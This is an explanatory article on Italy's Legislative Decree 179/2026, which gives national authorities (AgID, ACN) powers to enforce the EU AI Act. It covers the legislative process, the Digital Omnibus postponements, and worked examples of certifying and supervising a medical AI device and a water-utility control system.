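# Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026 implementing the EU AI Act

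## What the EU AI Act left to Italy and how the decree came about

Legislative Decree no. 179 of 7 October 2026, or Decree 179, is the Italian law that gives national authorities the powers to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. It governs how those authorities inspect and fine companies, and creates a supervised setting for testing new systems. It also adds Italy's own rules on matters such as dismissal, professional training and trade secrets. The government published it in issue 234 of the Official Gazette on 8 October 2026, and it entered into force on 23 October. According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, a commentary on an Italian legal website, the AI Act contains the substantive rules, while the decree supplies the institutions, inspections and penalties that Italy needs to apply them.

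### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024. An EU regulation binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national parliaments first turning it into domestic law. A directive instead sets a result that each country writes its own law to achieve.

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. The Italian government's explanatory report on the draft decree, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), distinguishes four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

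The EU AI Act bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. These include systems used to score citizens on their social behaviour and treat them badly because of it, and systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk because of either its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing loan applicants, sorting job applications, marking exams and examining asylum claims. Systems with these uses are called "stand-alone", and the Act exempts some that do only a narrow preparatory or procedural task. Annex I lists EU product laws, on medical devices, lifts and toys among others. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product. These systems are called "embedded".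 The distinction matters for the timetable below. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system conforms to the rules before selling it.

Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency requirements. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound and text as artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest class, for which the Act sets no comparable requirements.

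General-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build their applications, fall outside these risk categories. A separate chapter of the Act covers them, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Italian decree does not change this arrangement.

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a company in Bologna sells software that reads X-rays, it is the provider, and the hospital that buys the software is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and uses it on its own customers is both. For high-risk systems, the provider has most of the heavy duties. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in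 charge of oversight and keep the logs. But a deployer that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes on the provider's duties.

Decree 179 applies to the same people as the AI Act. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, these include providers who sell in the Union, wherever they are based, deployers located in the Union, importers, distributors, manufacturers who sell an AI system with their product under their own brand, and the representatives of foreign providers. They also include providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses the system's output inside it. For example, the rules cover a California firm that assesses job candidates for a Milan employer, even if its servers and staff are all in California.

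### Why a regulation still needs national law

The AI Act's duties bind everyone directly, but except for general-purpose models, the Act leaves most enforcement to the member states. Italy needed a decree of more than fifty articles because the EU cannot decide for it which national agency carries out inspections, what procedure the agency follows, and what rights the inspected company has.

The AI Act leaves several tasks to national law. Under Article 70, each member state must name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority designates and monitors notified bodies, which check whether products or systems meet EU requirements. A market surveillance authority inspects systems already on the market or in use, and can order corrections or withdrawal. One market surveillance authority must also act as the single point of contact for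 the Commission, other member states and the public.

A public agency in Italy can enter a company's premises, demand documents or impose a fine only if a law allows it to, so naming an authority is not enough. The preamble of the Italian government's June draft therefore cites the AI Act along with the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, the Italian codes on banking and finance, and Law 689 of 1981, the general Italian statute on administrative fines. The decree has to fit the new European duties into procedures that Italian officials and courts already use.

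The third task for member states is to write the rules authorities use to set individual fines. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximums, which reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. The fourth task comes from Article 57, which requires each state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which providers can develop and test AI systems for a limited time.

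A state that ignores these obligations breaks EU law, but they leave some room for choice. Italy divided the work among existing bodies, though it could have created a new AI regulator or handed everything to its data protection authority. The Italian legislator also added a rule on the nullity of automated dismissals, which the AI Act did not require.

### How Parliament delegated the task

Parliament did not write Decree 179. The government did, on Parliament's instructions.

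The Italian Constitution normally reserves lawmaking to Parliament, but Article 76 allows Parliament to delegate it to the government through a law that defines the subject, lays down principles and criteria, and sets a time limit. Within those bounds, the government can issue a legislative decree, which has the same force as an ordinary law. Italy routinely uses this method for long technical texts and for adapting national law to EU law.

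In the usual procedure, the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet, first approves a draft in a "preliminary" examination. The draft then goes to the competent committees of the Chamber and the Senate, and to any other bodies the delegating law names, for their opinions. The government must request these opinions but does not have to follow them. The Council of Ministers then approves the text a second time, with any changes, the President of the Republic signs it, and the Official Gazette publishes it. Each article needs support in the delegating law's criteria, because the Constitutional Court can strike down provisions that go beyond what Parliament delegated, even years later.

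Law 132 of 23 September 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), delegated to the government the power to issue the decree. It took effect on 10 October 2025. According to *Italy AI Law 132/2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, the law's 28 articles in six chapters also set general principles for the use of AI and rules for particular sectors, and authorise up to €1 billion of state-backed venture capital. *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the law as complementing the AI Act and giving the government broad powers to put the regulation's principles into practice and set detailed operational rules.

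Article 20 made AgID (Agenzia per l'Italia digitale, the government's digital agency) the notifying authority, and ACN (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, the national cybersecurity agency) the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS kept their role for the financial sector, and the data protection authority, the Garante, kept its existing remit. The division of responsibilities in Decree 179 therefore predates the decree by a year.

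Article 24 contains the delegation, and the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file sets out the criteria that Parliament attached to it. The government had to give the national authorities all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers provided for in the AI Act, including the power to require information from providers, to inspect remotely or on site, even without warning, and to check tests that providers carry out in real conditions. It also had to adapt the Italian system of penalties to Article 99 of the AI Act. It could leave details to secondary rules, and the draft therefore let the authorities issue their own implementing provisions within the limits of EU law. The government justifies this by arguing that technology and markets move faster than legislation. As a result, a company cannot learn everything it must do from the decree alone.

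The draft relied on every criterion in the second paragraph of Article 24 except letter h. A separate text, Legislative Decree 160/2026 (Decree 160), covers police use of AI, which needed its own framework, as well as civil and criminal liability.

Parliament gave the government twelve months. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, works out the last day as 10 October 2026.

### Late, like much of Europe

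The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Italy did so about ten weeks late, designating AgID and ACN through Article 20 of Law 132, which took effect in October. GLACIS's *The EU AI Act in Italy* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, dates the designation to August 2025, but this cannot be legally correct because the law was not yet in force.

The delay in giving Italy's AI authorities enforcement powers was more serious. The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its chapter on penalties since August 2025, but until 23 October 2026 Italy had no national rules under which ACN could take an AI Act case from the first inspection to the fine. For almost fifteen months after the deadline, the authorities lacked most of the powers they needed to enforce the Act. Other laws, above all data protection law, still applied during that time.

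Denmark passed a short implementing law in May 2025, which took effect on the deadline, 2 August. Spain had set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, before the AI Act was final, but its bill on AI governance was still a cabinet draft in March 2025. Germany missed the deadline, and in September 2025 its digital ministry circulated a draft that gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. Italy thus had a broad national AI law earlier than its large neighbours, and Cleary Gottlieb and the OECD both call it the first member state with a dedicated framework of this kind. But Denmark was well ahead of Italy on the narrower measures the AI Act required.

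Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus. According to its preamble (Gazzetta ufficiale dell’Unione europea, 2026), the technical standards for meeting the duties of high-risk system providers were late, as were the national frameworks for governance and conformity assessment, and this had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected. A provider would struggle to get a certificate from a notified body in a country where no authority is ready to designate such bodies.

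### Which duties apply, and from when

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The deadline for stand-alone systems, those on the Annex III list of uses, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems built into regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Italian IT firm noze gives the new dates in *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) and notes that the government coordinated the Italian penalties with them, so that no Italian authority punishes a company for breaching duties that do not yet apply under EU law.

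Much else already applies:

- The bans on unacceptable practices have applied since February 2025.
- Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, under the Commission's supervision.
- The transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content have applied since 2 August 2026. Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, a guide for small businesses, treats them as the main novelty of that date.

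For now, the Italian authorities' practical work under the AI Act concerns the bans and transparency. Hospitals, banks and employers that use high-risk systems have more than a year before most of the specific duties apply.

The postponement does not affect Italy's own rules, as noze points out to employers. The ban on fully automated dismissal is part of Italian employment law and applies whether or not the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so the December 2027 date does not apply to it.

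### From the June draft to the October signature

The Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to this draft and the one that became Decree 160 on 10 June 2026. In the Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), the government described training first, before the powers of the authorities, and called it the condition on which the whole national AI strategy depends. The decree's official title has a similar emphasis. It mentions the powers of the national authorities and the use of AI "in training", but not dismissals, health care or trade secrets, which the text also covers.

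The draft reached Parliament more than three weeks later, on 3 July, when the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, sent it to the President of the Senate, Ignazio La Russa. In his letter, at the front of the Senate file, Ciriani asked the committees to treat the matter as urgent although four opinions were still missing, from the Garante, ACN, AgID and the Unified Conference, in which the state meets the regions, provinces and municipalities. He promised to forward them as soon as they came in. He explained that the provisions needed to come into force as early as possible, and mentioned schools, public administration, health, work and justice as well as the powers of the authorities.

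Two of the four missing opinions were to come from the agencies that would have to run the new enforcement system, so committee members could start reading the draft without knowing what those agencies thought of it. The government was open about this shortcut. According to the act of the Conferenza Unificata (2026), the Prime Minister's office sent the draft to the Conference and, at the same time, sent it "con riserva" (with a reservation) to the department that deals with Parliament.

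At least two of the opinions followed within three weeks. The Garante Privacy adopted its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) on 14 July and announced it in its newsletter of 29 July. The Unified Conference held an extraordinary session on 20 July. According to the Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Esiti Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome* (2026), the associations of municipalities and provinces were in favour without conditions, and the regions were in favour but asked for a rewording. The under-secretary for technological innovation accepted their request during the session.

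On 24 July, while the Italian draft was still before Parliament, the EU published the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force three days later. The Omnibus amended the AI Act, so the government had to adjust the draft it had written in June. The decree received final approval eleven days after the Omnibus was published.

The Council of Ministers gave both decrees final approval on the evening of 4 August. At the same meeting, it approved a bill that would delegate to the government the implementation of 20 further EU directives and 7 regulations. The bill, which appears on the agenda reproduced by the builders' association ANCE in *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), covers AI among other subjects, so Decree 179 may not be the last Italian measure of its kind.

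The President signed the decree on 7 October, 64 days after the final approval, and the Gazette published it the next day. Some delay is normal in Italy, because the finance ministry's accountants check a decree's costs and the President's office examines it before signature. The August break also fell in this period. But all of this applied equally to Decree 160, which ministers had approved at the same meeting. NT+ Diritto reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) that Decree 160's rules would apply from 30 September. An Italian law normally enters into force fifteen days after publication, so the Gazette must have published Decree 160 in mid-September, about three weeks before Decree 179. Something specific to Decree 179 seems to have delayed it, but it is unclear what. The late adjustment to the Digital Omnibus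 is one possibility, though Decree 179 was not the only text that had to take account of it, and ministers had already approved the adjusted version in August.

Because of the delay, the President signed the decree only three days before the delegation expired on 10 October. Under Law 400 of 1988, on the workings of the Italian government, the date of signature determines whether a legislative decree meets the deadline. The government is also supposed to send the decree to the President at least twenty days before the delegation expires, which meant by 20 September. If the President had signed after 10 October, the whole decree would have been open to challenge before the Constitutional Court, unless Parliament had first granted more time.

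Some delegations for EU matters allow the government extra time. Under the usual rule, as described in a Senato della Repubblica dossier on an unrelated decree, the government gets three more months if Parliament's time for giving its opinion runs out in the last thirty days of the delegation or later. Even if that rule governed Law 132, it would probably not have helped. Parliament ordinarily has forty days under this procedure, and forty days from 3 July end on 12 August, well before the last month began. Sending the draft to Parliament early, with four opinions missing, kept the process moving in July but left the government little prospect of an extension in October.

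### What the decree contains and what changed

The June draft had 51 articles in five chapters, according to the explanatory report, but the Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), which explains the draft's costs, refers to 53. The published decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), which summarises an article from the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. The 51-article draft had the following layout.

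| Part of the June draft | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter I | 1 | Definitions |
| Chapter II, sections I and II | 2–12 | Scope, principles, national authorities and their coordination |
| Chapter II, section III | 13 | Notification of conformity assessment bodies |
| Chapter II, section IV | 14–18 | Market surveillance |
| Chapter II, section V | 19–25 | Penalties |
| Chapter II, section VI | 26–31 | Regulatory sandboxes |
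| Chapter II, sections VII and VIII | 32–34 | Changes to sector laws and further provisions |
| Chapters III to V | 35–51 | Training, professions, work, health and public administration; business information on data, algorithms and mathematical methods; finance |

Of the draft's 51 articles, 33 dealt with the authorities and their powers, the part that the AI Act required. The Italian additions are mainly in chapters III and IV.

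The article numbers that Studio Cataldi gives for the published decree match the draft as far as Article 17: principles in Article 3, the authorities in Articles 4 to 12, the notification system in Article 13, ACN's surveillance powers from Article 14, and the financial regulators in Article 17. The three extra articles must therefore come later. References above Article 17 need checking in any work based on the draft, including much of the professional commentary from June and July, which uses the old numbers.

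In its summary of the meeting of 4 August, ANCE lists four changes from the text of June:

- A new article involves the regions and the autonomous provinces (Trento and Bolzano) in the activities that the decree governs.
- The decree now spells out the powers of the Garante, but only for AI systems used in law enforcement, in migration and asylum, and in border control.
- The search for and selection of job candidates does not count as a final decision on hiring, even if a candidate fails to reach the next stage. The ban on fully automated employment decisions therefore does not cover it.
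- The text takes account of the Digital Omnibus.

The first two correspond closely to the bodies that gave opinions in July, which suggests that the consultation had some effect despite its late start. The third matters most for ordinary people because it narrows a protection in job applications, where many of them are most likely to encounter an algorithm in their working lives. Only the first is described as a whole new article, so the other two additional articles probably come from the Omnibus update or from splitting existing provisions.

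Through all of this the government left the division of work between AgID and ACN as Parliament had drawn it in 2025.

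## An AI system in a medical device: certification and market checks by AgID and ACN

Under this division, AgID's work comes before an AI system goes on sale and most of ACN's comes afterwards. Before the sale, the Bologna company that sells hospitals software for reading X-rays needs a certificate from a body that AgID supervises. After the sale, ACN can inspect the software together with the Ministry of Health, which oversees medical devices in Italy.

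The details below follow the June draft, the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo*. The wording may have changed before the government published the decree in October.

### Medical devices after the Digital Omnibus

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product's own safety law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU writes similar requirements into their product laws over time.

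The Digital Omnibus, published in the Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea as *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The other eleven entries, including the 2017 regulation on medical devices, remain in Section A, so the AI Act still applies directly to the Bologna software.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements can be limited because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. Device makers may then be able to drop some duplicate work. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as part of a separate revision of the device rules. If the EU adopts that change, much of the procedure described here will no longer apply to the company in this form.

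For now, the software meets both conditions for an embedded high-risk system. It is itself a medical device, and EU device law generally requires an outside body to certify software that provides information for a diagnosis.

The high-risk requirements for such products start on 2 August 2028. If the company sells its first copy before then, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A major retraining of the AI could count as such a change and end the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a rule that probably covers software for public hospitals. The rest of this example assumes that the company launches its product after August 2028.

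### Certification before the sale

The company applies for its certificate to a notified body, usually a private testing firm, rather than to AgID, and pays for the examination.

The company goes through a single examination, which follows the ordinary procedure for medical devices and adds the AI Act's requirements. The notified body looks at how the company manages risks, where its training images came from, how accurate the software is, and how a radiologist can oversee and overrule it. It also assesses the company's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. A small or medium-sized company, or one slightly larger, can use a simplified form for its technical documentation, which the notified body must accept.

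AgID decides which Italian bodies may do this work for the AI Act. Designation has three stages:

1. The body applies to AgID and specifies the kinds of AI system it wants to assess. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for this purpose. To examine the Bologna software, a body would need code AIP 0111, for AI under the medical device regulation, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. If the software also used a language model to write reports, the body would probably need the code for generative AI as well.
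2. AgID assesses whether the body is independent of the companies it will check, and whether it has enough competent staff. AgID may use the national accreditation body, Accredia, for this assessment.
3. AgID notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other evidence. The body can start work only if nobody objects.

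The Omnibus lets bodies that already certify medical devices assess compliance with the AI requirements under their existing designation, provided that the authority that granted it has checked their independence and competence against certain AI Act criteria. They must apply for a full AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

The preamble to the Omnibus describes this arrangement as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI requirements for devices begin. A body that wants to certify AI devices from August 2028 should therefore apply to AgID in 2027, and AgID needs a working procedure by then.

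A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law may also be able to file a single application and go through a joint assessment, if the product law provides for one. In Italy this would involve AgID, the authority named for the AI Act, and the Ministry of Health, which designates bodies for medical devices. The Omnibus makes the product authority responsible for the joint procedure unless the member state has named another authority for the AI Act, as Italy has. But it also requires existing device bodies to send their single application to the authority that designated them under the product law, which in Italy is the Ministry. The two authorities will have to agree on who does what. The June draft, which predates the Omnibus, contains only a general duty for AgID to cooperate with other authorities.

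### Audits, suspension and who pays

After designation, AgID monitors the notified body continuously, with regular and extraordinary audits. The audits also cover subsidiaries and subcontractors that do part of the body's work. If AgID finds shortcomings, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, but it must first hear the body and follow Law 241 of 1990, Italy's general law on administrative procedure. AgID can also fine notified bodies.

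A suspension or withdrawal also affects the body's customers. Under Article 36 of the AI Act, AgID must assess the effect on the certificates the body has issued and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months. AgID must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

When a notified body loses its designation altogether, its remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authority in the manufacturer's country confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take over responsibility for it. The Bologna company would have to find that second body quickly, while the first body's other customers were looking for one too.

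Notified bodies pay for AgID's checks on whether they still meet the requirements. The draft refers to Law 234 of 2012, under which authorities charge for such checks at public tariffs based on actual cost. The draft does not expressly mention the cost of the first assessment, before designation, but the general rule in Law 234 would probably allow AgID to charge for that too. The bodies will presumably pass these costs on to manufacturers in their fees.

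### ACN's powers after the sale

Under the AI Act, the authority that already supervises a Section A product also supervises the AI in it by default. For the Bologna software, that authority would have been the Ministry of Health alone. Article 74 allows a member state to choose a different authority if it ensures coordination between the two authorities, and Italy chose ACN.

This choice lets one agency build expertise in AI across all products, from toys to lifts. It also requires manufacturers to deal with two authorities and a cybersecurity agency to judge medical software. The draft addresses both issues through joint supervision, described below.

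Article 15 gives ACN the supervisory powers in the AI Act and in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. ACN can:

- demand technical documents and information about the supply chain
- examine the data that the company used to train and test the software, including by remote access
- obtain the source code, if it needs the code to assess conformity and checks on the documents and data have not been enough
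- enter business premises and inspect without notice, and carry out some inspections remotely
- acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them

The draft mentions unannounced inspections only for tests in real conditions, where a provider tries out a system on real users before selling it. The power to carry out ordinary inspections unannounced comes from the 2019 regulation, so a company that reads only the Italian decree could miss it.

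The Omnibus extended the AI Act's rules for tests in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox to Section A products, including medical devices. Previously, the rules covered only Annex III systems, such as software for sorting job applications. The Bologna company could therefore try a prototype in a hospital under these rules if it also followed the medical device rules on clinical studies. ACN could check how the company was running the test and visit the hospital without warning.

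When ACN finds a problem, what it can do depends on the kind of problem. Article 16 of the draft refers to four procedures in the AI Act:

| AI Act article | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The system poses a risk and breaks the rules | The company never tested the software on images from older X-ray machines, and it misses fractures on them |
| 80 | The provider wrongly treats an Annex III system as not high-risk | A supplier describes software that ranks job applicants as a simple filing tool |
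| 82 | The system follows the rules but still poses a risk | The software passed every test, but doctors in practice trust it too much |
| 83 | The system has a formal defect | The CE marking or the declaration of conformity is missing |

If a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, ACN orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to do so, or less if the product law sets a shorter period. If the company does not comply, ACN can ban or restrict the system in Italy, and must inform the Commission and the other member states.

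Article 74 of the AI Act replaces these procedures with those in the product law if the product law offers equivalent protection and has the same aim. The medical device regulation has procedures for dangerous and non-compliant devices. The Ministry of Health could therefore argue that its own procedure applies to the Bologna software, even though the Italian draft names ACN as the competent authority for the AI Act's measures.

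### When the software misses a tumour

Suppose in 2029 an update makes the software worse at recognising one type of lung tumour. A radiologist relies on the software, and a patient gets the right diagnosis months too late.

Under Article 16, an ACN case can begin in four ways: a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, a report from another authority, or ACN's own initiative.

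The company's incident reports will usually not reach ACN, because for medical devices the AI Act only requires reports of incidents that breach obligations protecting fundamental rights. The company reports physical harm to the Ministry of Health under the medical device regulation, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health. It would have to report under the AI Act if, for example, the software missed tumours more often in women because the training images came mostly from men, and this amounted to unlawful discrimination.

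ACN therefore ordinarily depends on the Ministry to alert it. Article 8 of the draft requires a sector authority to inform ACN promptly if it has reason to think a product it is checking contains an AI system covered by the AI Act. This works only if the officials who receive the incident report realise that AI may have played a part. A report that describes a late diagnosis and mentions the software only as part of the radiology equipment could easily stay within the Ministry.

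A complaint avoids that risk. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, so the patient, the radiologist or a patients' association could write to ACN. A complaint can lead to an investigation and an order against the company, but the patient would have to seek compensation in court.

ACN can also act on its own initiative, for instance after press reports or a warning from AgID about the notified body that certified the software. Article 7 of the draft requires AgID and the market surveillance authorities to make agreements on sharing information and responding quickly to serious incidents.

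ACN and the Ministry then supervise jointly. The draft does not assign individual tasks to either of them. It would be sensible for the Ministry to handle the clinical questions and for ACN to examine the update, the training data and the software's logs. The logs may be a weak point. The AI Act requires the hospital to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but a tumour that the software missed may take longer than six months to be discovered.

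ACN can also draw on people outside both institutions. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, these include the sector authorities' local offices, the customs agency and the Guardia di finanza, Italy's financial police.

If the case raises a question of discrimination, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask ACN for its documents on the system. Under the Omnibus, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the information from the provider or deployer if necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws to question the company directly.

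If the software turns out to break the rules, the company may also have to pay for the investigation. Article 10 of the draft applies Italy's market surveillance decree, Legislative Decree 157/2022, to most of ACN's work, including the decree's rules on recovering the cost of checks on non-compliant products.

### When two authorities disagree

ACN and the Ministry of Health could disagree about who is competent, or about whether the AI or the rest of the device caused the harm. Article 8 of the draft refers to the 2022 decree for conflicts of competence. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, the industry ministry, Italy's liaison office for market surveillance, then calls the authorities to a technical meeting, which can deal with a single case or a whole category of products.

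The meeting is meant to help the authorities reach agreement, and the report mentions no time limit or power to impose a solution. Such a meeting may be enough to settle a dispute over paperwork. A slow disagreement would be more serious if a faulty device were still in use in hospitals, although the Ministry could act under the medical device rules in the meantime.

Law 132 created a Coordination Committee at the Prime Minister's office, made up of the heads of AgID, ACN and the government's department for digital transformation. The financial authorities join when the Committee discusses matters within their competence. The draft does not give the Ministry of Health a similar right.

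The Committee can give the authorities common guidance on their agreements with each other and on the guidelines they publish. AgID and ACN must inform it when they conclude an agreement and when they start negotiating one under Article 7. The draft gives the Committee no power to decide individual cases, and it leaves the powers of the Garante and of AGCOM, the communications regulator, unchanged.

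The guidelines may be the most useful result of this coordination for the Bologna company. The AI Act allows national authorities to advise companies, especially smaller ones, on how to comply. If the advice concerns a field with its own EU rules, such as medical devices, they must consult the authorities for that field as appropriate. For instance, the company could learn from a joint ACN and Ministry guide on software updates which changes require a new certificate.

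### A water utility's control system

A water utility faces a different procedure if it buys an AI system that monitors water quality and shuts off the supply when it detects contamination. This is a stand-alone high-risk system under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supply and road traffic.

The supplier checks its own system against the AI Act's requirements and declares that it conforms. It does not need a notified body, so AgID plays no part in the certification. Under the Omnibus, a system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, subject to certain conditions.

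The supplier must, however, register the system. Providers register most Annex III systems in a largely public EU database. For critical infrastructure, the AI Act requires registration in a national register instead, since a public list of the systems that protect the water supply could help an attacker. Article 14 of the draft makes ACN responsible for this register. ACN must coordinate it with Italy's contact point for the protection of critical entities, which a 2024 decree set up. The X-ray software goes into neither AI register, because the AI Act requires registration only for Annex III systems.

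The Omnibus also affects which water systems count as high-risk. It excludes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency, convenience or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Software that runs pumps at night because electricity is cheaper would normally not be high-risk, but it would be if a fault could let the pressure drop and draw dirty water into the pipes. The utility and its supplier therefore have to consider the effects of a failure as well as the software's purpose.

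Incident reporting is more direct than for the medical device because ACN does not have to wait for a ministry to pass on the information. If a fault seriously and irreversibly disrupts the water supply, the provider must report it to ACN within two days of learning of it.

### Systems that stay with the European AI Office

ACN does not supervise every AI system in Italy. Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

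The first group has exceptions, including systems related to products under Annex I and systems for critical infrastructure. The Bologna company's X-ray software would therefore remain under ACN and the Ministry of Health even if the company had built it on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise only the model. The same applies to the water utility's control system. The exceptions do not cover the second group, so a diagnostic tool inside a very large search engine would appear to come under the AI Office.

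The AI Office's exclusive power covers providers, and covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. For example, if a hospital drafts letters to patients with a general chatbot, and the same company built both the chatbot and its model, the AI Office supervises the company and ACN supervises the hospital.

If ACN suspects the company itself, it can still send the AI Office a reasoned request setting out the facts and the rules the company may have broken. The AI Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not. Such requests go through the national single point of contact, which in Italy is ACN. Before inspecting premises in Italy, the AI Office must inform ACN if the company or its representative is based there. It can also ask ACN to carry out the inspection on its behalf.

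When an AI system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it and assigns the work to notified bodies. The Commission could choose an Italian body designated by AgID, which the provider would pay directly.

### No new money

The decree gives AgID and ACN these tasks without new funds. According to the Governo italiano's *Bozza D.lgs. IA autorita formazione lavoro Relazione tecnica* (2026), which covers the costs of the draft, the authorities must use the staff, equipment and money that existing law gives them, at no additional cost to public finances. Such clauses are common in Italian legislative decrees. This one is in tension with Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources, including enough permanently available staff with a thorough understanding of AI.

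The government points to ACN's authorised staff of 669. That number covers every post the agency may fill, and its main job is national cybersecurity, so the figure gives little indication of how many people can examine the training data of a medical device. The government concedes in its report that AgID is short of staff.

The agencies do have some other sources of income:

- Notified bodies pay for AgID's audits.
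- Companies pay for investigations that find their products non-compliant.
- Fines return to the agency that imposed them, through the state budget, with priority for its work on AI.

None of this money is likely to pay for building up a team, because it arrives only after the agency has done the work and its amount is hard to predict. AgID's share of the fines will probably be small, because the draft limits its fining power to its role as notifying authority. The arrangement also gives ACN a financial interest in imposing fines, which is awkward because ACN must also decide whether a warning would be enough.

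AgID's task looks manageable despite the shortage. It supervises testing bodies, which are far fewer than the companies that sell AI, and it can use Accredia's staff. Many of the bodies that apply will already have passed similar checks under the medical device rules. If AgID falls behind, the Bologna company can also use a notified body in Germany or the Netherlands, whose certificate is valid throughout the EU, so the delay would mainly hurt Italian testing firms, which would lose business.

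ACN is harder to replace. It covers the whole Italian market except the areas reserved for other authorities, and it already has to enforce the bans and the transparency duties. The Ministry of Health can contribute medical knowledge and inspectors, but the decree gives it no new money either. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives ACN time to train or recruit specialists, though only within its existing budget. By contrast, the Omnibus provides for adequate resources for the EU's own supervisor, the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

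Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' resources. The next report, due by 2 August 2027, should show whether Italy has assigned specialists to this work.

### Rules still to come

Several parts of the system need further acts before they can work fully. These are the main ones in the draft for certification and market checks:

| Subject | Who adopts it | Draft article | Deadline |
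|---|---|---|---|
| How to calculate the cost of checks on non-compliant products | Prime Minister, on ACN's proposal and with the economy minister | 10 | 90 days after entry into force |
| How ACN uses its inspection powers and adopts measures | Prime Minister, on ACN's proposal | 15 | None |
| Register of critical-infrastructure systems | Head of ACN, in agreement with AgID | 14 | None |
| How ACN handles complaints | Head of ACN | 18 | None |
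| Assessment and designation of notified bodies | AgID | 13 | None |
| Information sharing and response to serious incidents | AgID and the market surveillance authorities, by agreement | 7 | None |

The 90 days run from 23 October 2026 to 21 January 2027. As of early December 2026, none of these acts appears to be in force. Only the act on cost recovery has a deadline, although the rules on inspections matter more to a company that ACN inspects.

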